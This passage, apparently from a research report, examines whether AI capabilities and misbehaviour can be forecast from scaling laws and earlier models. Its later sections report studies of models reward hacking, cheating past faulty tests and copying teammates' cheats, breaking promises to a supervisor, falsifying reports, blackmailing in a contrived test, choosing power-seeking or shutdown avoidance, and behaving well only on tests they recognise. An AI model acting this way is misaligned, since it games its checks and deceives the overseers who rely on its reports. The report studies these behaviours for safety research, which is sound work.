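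Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step reduces predictability, using five families of models and twelve sets of questions. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's result. On a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. After the rescaling, only about 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation that high, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

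To forecast accuracy, then, a developer has to predict how much probability the model will give to specific wrong answers, and can't get this from an average loss. Averaging over many tasks makes forecasting easier, for the same reason that averaging over tokens does. But a safety claim is usually about one dangerous ability, and an average over dozens of ordinary ones may be of little use in predicting it.

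### Eighteen tasks out of 46

The most sobering count comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from a study in which Samir Gadre and colleagues had trained language models of many sizes on several collections of text. Gadre and colleagues had proposed that a task score follows

$$y=a\,e^{cL}+b$$

so that a plot of the score against the exponential of the loss, suitably scaled, is a straight line. Lourie and his co-authors found that this described 18 of the 46 tasks well, or 39 per cent. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

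- *Inverse scaling*: the score falls as the loss improves.
- *Nonmonotonic scaling*: the score changes direction at least once.
- *Noisy scaling*: the score tends to improve, but the points scatter widely.
- *Trendless scaling*: the score has no clear relation to the loss.
- *Breakthrough scaling*: the score stays low and then climbs steeply, along an S-shaped curve.

The tasks came from well-known benchmarks that developers routinely use. But the 39 per cent figure describes one set of experiments and one family of curves, and the share could be quite different for another set. Performance on a task in the breakthrough group may follow a regular pattern and still be very hard to forecast from models that have not yet started to improve on it.

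The choice of text for measuring loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a mixture of sources. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday descriptions, both sets of models followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on a collection of computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better at the same loss. On CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better than the C4 models with loss measured on C4, but worse with loss measured on code.

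Both plots showed the same models and scores, and only the horizontal axis differed. A model that has seen little code will have a high loss on code however well it handles ordinary English, so its points shift along that axis. OpenAI's published losses were measured on a sample of code, so the same problem affects any attempt to infer general ability from them.

Small details of a test can matter as much. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared both in Gadre's study and in a later one by Ian Magnusson and colleagues. The two studies used different numbers of answer choices for CommonsenseQA, and the score changed direction in one but followed a clean scaling law in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in the later study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity is therefore a failure of measurement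 that better experiments could remove. Lourie and his co-authors accept this, and compare the problem to the difficulty of training neural networks before engineers made it routine. For now, a developer has to establish that a law exists at all for each task and each way of testing it.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) popularised the term and collected many examples. One was three-digit addition, on which the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero and the larger ones scored far better.

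Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in ability often come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is *p*<sup>10</sup>. As *p* rises from 50 to 70, 90 and 97 per cent, the score goes from 0.1 to 3, 35 and 74 per cent, so steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden jump in ability. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic became a smooth rise. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

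This explains many of the jumps, but it is less reassuring for safety because many harms are also all-or-nothing. An attack program with one wrong instruction usually fails, so the strict score measures what a defender cares about. A developer who knows *p* can calculate the strict score in advance, but only by making an assumption about how errors cluster. If a model that gets the first step right nearly always gets the rest right, *p*<sup>10</sup> is far too low an estimate of the strict score.

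Partial credit doesn't always restore the trend, either. In the multiple-choice experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which rewards a model for putting more probability on the correct choice, and found it barely more predictable than the rescaled probabilities. They also cite work by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, who concluded that some abilities become predictable only once the loss has fallen below a threshold. A developer whose small models all have losses above that threshold has no trend in scores to extrapolate. In their later study of small models, Lourie and colleagues similarly conclude that a careful choice of metric removes only some of the irregularity.

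### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest to find tasks with inverse scaling and described eleven winners in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. For example, a man takes a bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $5, and he wins. The correct answer is no, because the bet loses $89.50 on average.

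Before the question, the prompt gives the model several worked examples in which every good bet happened to pay off and every bad one lost. Judging each bet by its odds fits these examples just as well as judging it by its result. Larger models were better at picking up the pattern in the examples, and up to a point this made them more likely to judge by the result, which is the wrong rule.

OpenAI reported that accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell from its smallest model through to GPT-3.5, then rose to nearly 100 per cent with GPT-4. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted a further fall. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the eleven prize tasks on PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much compute as any in the original contest. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023) reports that performance on six of the tasks fell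 and then recovered, while only four still showed inverse scaling.

One plausible explanation for a U-shape is that medium-sized models learn a shortcut, while larger ones learn the intended task well enough to override it. The turning point would then be a regime change in the sense used earlier, and we couldn't tell where it lies from the smaller models' scores. A dangerous ability that seems to fade as models grow could also return at larger sizes.

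### Breaks in the curve

Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed an equation in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023) that can describe all of these shapes. It joins several power laws end to end, with a smooth bend, or break, between each and the next. With one break, it is

$$y=a+b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

where *y* might be the error rate on a task and *x* the compute. Well before the break, the error above its floor *a* falls with exponent *c*<sub>0</sub>. Well after it, the exponent is *c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>. The constant *d* is the compute at which the break occurs, and *f* sets how gradual it is. A negative *c*<sub>1</sub> can make the error rise again.

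The equation is flexible enough to fit past data well, but that doesn't show it can forecast a break. Suppose a developer has four models, the largest with a thousand times the compute of the smallest, and wants to predict the error of a model with 10,000 times the compute of the largest. Take *a* = 0, *b* = 0.8, *c*<sub>0</sub> = 0.1 and *f* = 0.5, and compare a curve with no break to three curves that each have one break. After the break, the error falls faster in two of the three (*c*<sub>1</sub> = 0.3) and rises in the other (*c*<sub>1</sub> = −0.2).

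| Compute, relative to the smallest model | No break | Break at 1,000,000, then faster fall | Break at 100,000, then faster fall | Break at 100,000, then rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 16.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 40.1% |

The four curves agree to every printed digit on the developer's data but differ tenfold at the target. In principle, the developer could still detect the break in the data, since the first and third curves differ by about 0.0006 percentage points at a relative compute of 1,000. But the developer would need more than six billion questions to reduce the test's random error to that size.

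A gradual break is easier to detect. If *f* is 2 instead of 0.5, the third curve is about 6 per cent below the first at a relative compute of 1,000, and a careful fit might detect the bend. A developer can also train a model near the suspected break. But no fitting method will reveal a sharp break well beyond the data, and only some knowledge of its cause could show where to expect it.

To test how well such curves transfer, Hu and colleagues fitted logistic and broken scaling laws to one family of models and applied them to others with different training text, sizes and designs. The errors were about four times as large as on new runs from the original family, even though the researchers used each model's true loss instead of a forecast.

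They then replaced the fixed equation with a small neural network, trained on thousands of records of how accuracy changed during training. For each new run, they gave the network the first fifth of the run and the model's probabilities for individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic law. Its uncertainty estimates were also good, as ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of results contained 77.6 per cent.

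On eight of the ten main groups of tasks, a simpler version given only past accuracies did better than one also given the average loss. So averaging the loss seems to discard much of what is useful for predicting abilities. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is moderately good at everything and the other is excellent at prose and poor at arithmetic. The network still needs data from the start of the run it is predicting, so it is more useful for early warning during training than for forecasts made beforehand. The tests also included no model larger than 12 billion parameters.

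### Models with the same loss

The best evidence in favour of loss comes from experiments that hold the training text fixed. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models from different points in training. For each, they measured the loss on ordinary text, *L<sub>x</sub>*, and the loss on the correct answers to test questions, *L<sub>y</sub>*. The two followed a shifted power law:

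$$L_y\approx K\,(L_x-E_x)^{\kappa}+E_y$$

*E<sub>x</sub>* and *E<sub>y</sub>* are the two irreducible losses, and *K* and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time to see which changes moved models onto a different curve. Training on different text moved them a long way, and even removing duplicate documents from the same text had a visible effect. The model's size, the optimiser settings and the length of text it could process had little or no effect, and changing the tokenizer had a minor one.

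If two models have learned from the same text and predict it equally well, their design seems to matter very little. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared Llama, a transformer like most language models, with Mamba, which processes text quite differently. When trained on the same text, the two fell on almost the same curve.

In their later study, Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and rely on it, although Lourie had earlier found most tasks unpredictable. These positions are compatible because the correspondence implies that a new model will match an existing one with the same loss and the same training text, but it can't be used to predict the score at a loss that no model has yet reached. On a task with a sudden jump, all models with a loss of 2.1 might fail and all those with a loss of 1.9 succeed. This would fit the correspondence perfectly and still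 surprise anyone who had tested only the first group.

For a safety claim, this supports applying one model's test results to another with equal loss, for example after a design change that makes training cheaper. Even for this use, the evidence is limited. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained their own models at only about 420 million parameters, though they added larger public ones, and they measured loss on the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this loss is predictable but that later steps in scoring weaken the predictability. One Mamba model in the Mayilvahanan study never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, yet its loss on the answers followed the curve closely. Developers also often change their training text, the one change that reliably breaks the correspondence.

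### What reinforcement learning changes

All the evidence so far concerns pretrained models. RL can raise ability while the loss barely moves, and the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is only one instance. The fullest figures are in the response that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote to OpenAI's proposal. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of that response, lists the pretraining losses alongside scores on AECI, an index of general capability:

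| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model, the model with the lower loss scored higher, as one would expect from pretraining alone. Anthropic's models showed a smaller mismatch between loss and score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

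Some of the gain came from o1 and o3 reasoning for longer at the time of use, but models learn to reason productively at length through RL. The distinction matters little for a forecast, because someone who knew GPT-4o's score and had a perfect prediction of o3's loss would have expected almost no progress.

Trends in ability over time have changed too. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5 managed tasks of about 30 seconds and GPT-4 tasks of about 4 minutes. METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that it doubled about every three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025. Over two years, the horizon grows about 11-fold at the original rate and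 about 116-fold at the faster one, so a forecast that extended the first trend would have been too low by a factor of about ten.

Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and scoring each on how well it predicted later results. For three of the four measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before they existed, so its good fit is no evidence that anyone could have forecast the change.

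Epoch's fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model has five attempts and no outside tools. This measure showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch suggests that recent RL has not concentrated on working under limits like these. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply because a program can check answers automatically. An index built from those subjects may overstate how much progress sped up in others.

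A more sceptical forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that the speed-up in both the time horizon and Epoch's index could be a shared artefact, partly because researchers design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested a narrower worry, that METR treated its estimates of human working times as exact. Allowing for their uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, which makes the growth rate hard to dismiss as a statistical accident. The horizons themselves were much less secure, since a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. The check also doesn't address the objection about which tasks METR chose. The large difference between 4o and o3 at one moment, under one index, suggests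 that at least a good part of the change was real.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist looks at the companies separately. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Some observers attribute Anthropic's change to AI agents that now help to develop new models, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same one-time gain from RL on reasoning as OpenAI, only later. Both explanations fit the scores, but a one-time gain leaves a new steady trend, while help from ever better agents could make the trend steepen again.

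### Fitting curves to reinforcement learning

Researchers have begun to fit laws to RL itself. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They modelled the share of problems a model solves, *R*, as an S-shaped function of the RL compute, *C*:

$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

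The score starts at *R*<sub>0</sub> and approaches a ceiling *A*, reaching half the gain at *C*<sub>mid</sub>. The exponent *B* sets how quickly the score climbs. Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices raise the ceiling, while others only change how fast a model approaches it. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run and accurately predicted the score at 100,000.

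That result makes RL look more predictable, but the extrapolation covered a factor of two in compute, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across a factor of 10,000. Longer extrapolations from early results are riskier. When *C* is much smaller than *C*<sub>mid</sub>, the gain is approximately (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>)(*C*/*C*<sub>mid</sub>)<sup>*B*</sup>, so a run with a low ceiling *A* and a small *C*<sub>mid</sub> can produce the same early results as one with a higher ceiling and a larger *C*<sub>mid</sub>.

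Suppose two training methods both start with a score of 20 per cent, with *B* = 1. One has a ceiling of 50 per cent and reaches half its gain at 1,000 hours. The other has a ceiling of 80 per cent and reaches half its gain at 2,000 hours. After 100 hours the scores are 22.7 and 22.9 per cent, a difference too small to detect with a test of a few thousand problems. After 10,000 hours they are 47 and 70 per cent.

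These experiments also tested the model on the same kind of problems it was trained on, with answers that a program could check. The fitted curve predicts how well the model will do on more of those problems. We would need separate measurements to know whether RL on mathematics also makes a model better at finding security flaws or persuading people.

### The disagreement in 2026

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall several times faster, but Techkoll reports no corresponding break in either Epoch's capability index or the METR Capability Index. If loss reflects even part of what makes a model capable, a break that large should have been visible in both indices.

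On 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation. Loss is measured one prediction at a time, but on the tests behind the capability indices a model can write many tokens before it answers, and models differ in how well they use them. Scores can therefore rise through better use of output tokens while the loss barely changes. According to Techkoll, the three researchers think the balance between the two has shifted from one OpenAI model to the next.

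The hypothesis would explain both episodes. From GPT-4o to o3, nearly all of the progress came from longer reasoning, so the indices rose but the loss stayed the same. In 2026, more of the progress may have come from pretraining, while gains from the use of output tokens slowed. Overall progress could then have continued at about the same rate.

METR published this as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports, and the note presents its hypothesis only as a possibility. One could test it by giving every OpenAI model since GPT-3.5 the same questions and requiring an immediate answer, without any reasoning first. If the hypothesis is right, the scores should follow the loss, staying flat until early 2026 and then improving sharply. If they rise steadily instead, the break probably reflects how OpenAI measured its loss, or the narrow sample of code it used, more than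 what its models can do.

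## Can misbehaviour be predicted from smaller or earlier models?

Developers can predict some kinds of misbehaviour fairly well if the training method, the tests and how people use the model stay the same. Past rates are a poor guide when any of these changes, and several usually change at once with a new model.

Misbehaviour is also mostly a side effect that developers try to remove once they notice it, whereas pretraining steadily pushes loss down. A trend in the rate of misbehaviour therefore partly reflects what developers noticed and how they responded.

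### Optimising against an imperfect scorer

When no program can check an answer, developers often score it with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model makes mistakes, and a language model optimised hard enough against it will produce answers that score well but are not good. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives equations for how true quality rises and then falls as this optimisation continues.

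Human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

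They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. In RL, training changes the language model itself. To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(*q*/*p*) over the new answers, where *p* is an answer's probability before optimisation and *q* its probability afterwards. Writing *d* for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score, relative to the starting model, followed

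$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The two methods have different values of α and β. Quality improves faster at first when α is larger and starts to fall sooner when β is larger. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-*n* sampling gives the best answers at *d* = 2.5, where the gold score is 1.25. At *d* = 5 the answers are no better than at the start, although the proxy score has kept rising.

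Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data from up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still predicted the results when they tested it with up to 60,000. This was a short extrapolation in *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence for best-of-*n* sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the sixtyfold increase in *n* raised *d* only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer could use small proxies to predict the peak for a larger one. The size of the language model mattered less, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same *d*. This is encouraging for prediction from smaller models, though two sizes are very few to establish a trend. The researchers also left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance and did not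 fit the trend. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the researchers varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for it.

A simple theory accounts for only part of the curve. It assumes that the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If quality and noise vary equally, half of any gain in the proxy's score is real improvement and half is noise. Gao and colleagues proved that under these assumptions true quality grows more slowly than the proxy's score but never falls. In their experiments it did fall, so either the noise does not fit these assumptions or something else is also lowering true quality.

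The RL formula also fits a different family of training methods, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-*n* formula, fit about as well as the RL formula, so these data can't show which of the two curves to extrapolate.

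Ordinary training has no gold model. A developer sees the proxy's score rise throughout and has to collect human judgements to find out whether quality has peaked. Gao and colleagues also simulated human judgements with a network of the same design as the proxies, and real people may disagree with a reward model in less orderly ways.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Researchers can also extrapolate from a small number of queries to a larger number on the same model. Yes-or-no results from small tests reveal little about rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in a single trial but has an elicitation probability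 of 0.0001.

Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will go as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores in the test sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, implies that under fairly general conditions the upper tail follows one of three patterns. The researchers assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten points and extend it. In terms of the probabilities themselves, this gives

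$$-\ln Q(n)=K\,n^{-c}$$

where *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, and *K* and *c* are fitted constants.

Suppose *Q* is 0.0001 for one query in 100 and 0.001 for one in 1,000. The left-hand side then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, *Q* will be about 0.006 for one query in 10,000 and 0.02 for one in 100,000. The worst query in a large deployment would then produce the behaviour about one time in 50, although no query in the test came close to that rate.

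This is a fitted law with some theory behind it, since a theorem suggests the curve's shape and measurements supply its constants. To test it, the researchers had a language model write queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the curve to small samples of these queries and compared its forecasts with samples of up to 90,000. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the prediction for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86 per cent of cases.

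Across all the settings tested, 72 per cent of the forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in absolute terms was below 0.02. Underestimates matter most for safety, and 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, was too low 72 per cent of the time, so the bulk of the queries is a poor guide to the extremes.

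The method also worked for other behaviours. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers caution that the model's answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

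All of these forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Attackers break this assumption on purpose. A trick that appears once in a million test queries may appear in thousands of real ones the day after someone posts it online. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would at least keep the sample up to date. They also tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to the billions that popular models handle in a day is an increase of a millionfold or more. The curve also describes one finished model, so a developer would need to repeat the measurements for the next one.

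### Reward-seeking in one training run

Predicting the next model's behaviour requires knowing how training changes behaviour. Much of the recent work on this concerns two related problems, reward hacking and reward-seeking. Reward hacking means getting a high score through actions the designers didn't intend, such as writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. Reward-seeking means working out what would score well and then doing it.

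Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains that reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A well-known game-playing program reward hacked by steering its boat in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of a scorer. A model that could fake a test result but refrains because it expects a grader to notice is reward-seeking, yet it behaves well. A developer who counts only bad actions would find nothing wrong with that model until it concluded that nobody was checking.

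Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used four copies of the model saved at different stages of an RL run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers made two versions of each copy and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one version's documents, the automated grader that scores o3's code prefers one style of Python and users prefer another. The other version's documents reverse these preferences. If the first version writes in the first style 80 per cent of the time and the second does so 30 per cent of the time, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 points. The documents have to set the grader against users because a helpful model that learned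 only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The researchers used training documents instead of a prompt because capable models can recognise a claim in a prompt as a test.

They repeated this for three choices of style and every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law included as a control), producing 36 retrained models for each stage of the run. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late stages, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. Of the four main tests, two showed a clear rise and two gave mixed results.

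The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please one authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to that model's weak training.

They then replaced style with honesty. In one test, o3 has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and can finish the task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

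| Stage of the run | Documents indicate that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents indicate that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the columns grew from 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, which is log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) for a rate *r*. A second test that pressured the model to falsify a report showed the same pattern.

The table shows that a forecast of misbehaviour extrapolated from two stages of the same model can depend on what the test suggests is being graded. If the test suggested that honesty was being graded, a developer would see broken promises fall from 24 to 9 per cent between the two stages and might forecast further improvement. If it suggested the opposite, the developer would see them more than double.

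### The attempt to reproduce it

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model. Its developer has published copies from before and after its training by RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers. vigji used the same approach of teaching each copy, through synthetic documents, what the grader and another authority preferred, but found no growth in reward-seeking.

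Both results can be right. Olmo 3 and o3 come from different developers and had different training data and RL tasks. The o3 study also followed a commercial run through several stages, while vigji compared a public model before and after. A study could also fail to find the effect because the model didn't learn what was in the documents. Højmark and colleagues found that their retrained models seldom recalled the documents in some settings, and they offer this as one possible reason for their weaker results.

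Olmo models can also develop this family of problems. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters that learned to hack its rewards during RL and also became misaligned on broader tests. The mismatch does count against a general law that RL on checkable tasks always increases reward-seeking. The o3 trend is good evidence about o3 and a reason to check other models, but not a basis for predicting their rates of reward-seeking.

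More runs would help. vigji has published the code, training documents and test outputs, so other researchers can look for the cause of the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a formal account of why RL makes some traits more common.

### The effect of training choices

Misbehaviour can change a great deal while a model's size stays the same. Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. On one of the style choices, the training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. A curve that plots misbehaviour against size or compute can't represent these changes, and the difference between the two models suggests that even a known training choice affects different models by very different amounts.

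Developers may not know which of their choices matter. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers) but not RL. This version had three traits that other models lacked: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

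Deleting the training examples that display a trait is often a poor way to remove it. Engels and Nanda traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the "teacher", the earlier model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. They still don't know which features of the remaining examples pass the traits on to the new model.

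An earlier model's misbehaviour can help predict that of a later model trained on its answers, even when those answers have been carefully filtered. But the link depends on which model produced the answers, so a developer who switches to a different one may break a trend that had held for several generations.

### From one agent to many

All the rates so far come from models working alone, but developers increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether a rate measured on single agents carries over to such teams.

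Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents that couldn't finish the task to stop and explain why. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to get past the faulty test. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone.

In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

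Suppose a developer knows only the single-agent cheating rate of 7 per cent and plans a team of 16. If each agent initially cheats independently at that rate, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one will cheat. If the system accepts the cheat and every agent then looks at the record, Vaid's rates imply that about 66 per cent of agents will cheat in the next round, on average, which is more than nine times the single-agent rate.

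Even the starting rate did not carry over. In Vaid's teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68. A change in wording that a developer might not think to record had changed the cheating rate several-fold.

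Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may work as permission, or it may simply show agents a method that works. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that permission matters. Seeing the method also seems to matter. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw one still cheated, far more than when agents worked alone.

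The behaviour also spread without labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share down to 12 per cent. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always persist.

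A developer could try to fit a curve to groups directly, but the curve would differ from model to model. When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, the cheating rate rose from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

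Vaid thinks that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. But Opus 5.5's clean record can't be assumed to hold for other Claude models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found in *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026) that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Those experiments and Vaid's differed in too many ways to tell how much of the contrast comes from the models. Vaid's experiments are also limited, since most began with a planted cheat and all involved programming problems with one faulty test.

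### When a model recognises the test

Every forecast in this section is based on test results, and models are getting better at recognising tests. For example, five successive models might each misbehave 10 per cent of the time, except in tests they recognise, where they never misbehave. If they recognise 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of tests, their measured rates of misbehaviour will be 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 per cent. Extending this straight line gives a measured rate of zero for the sixth model. If that model recognises every test, the forecast will be correct, but the model will still misbehave 10 per cent of the time in ordinary use.

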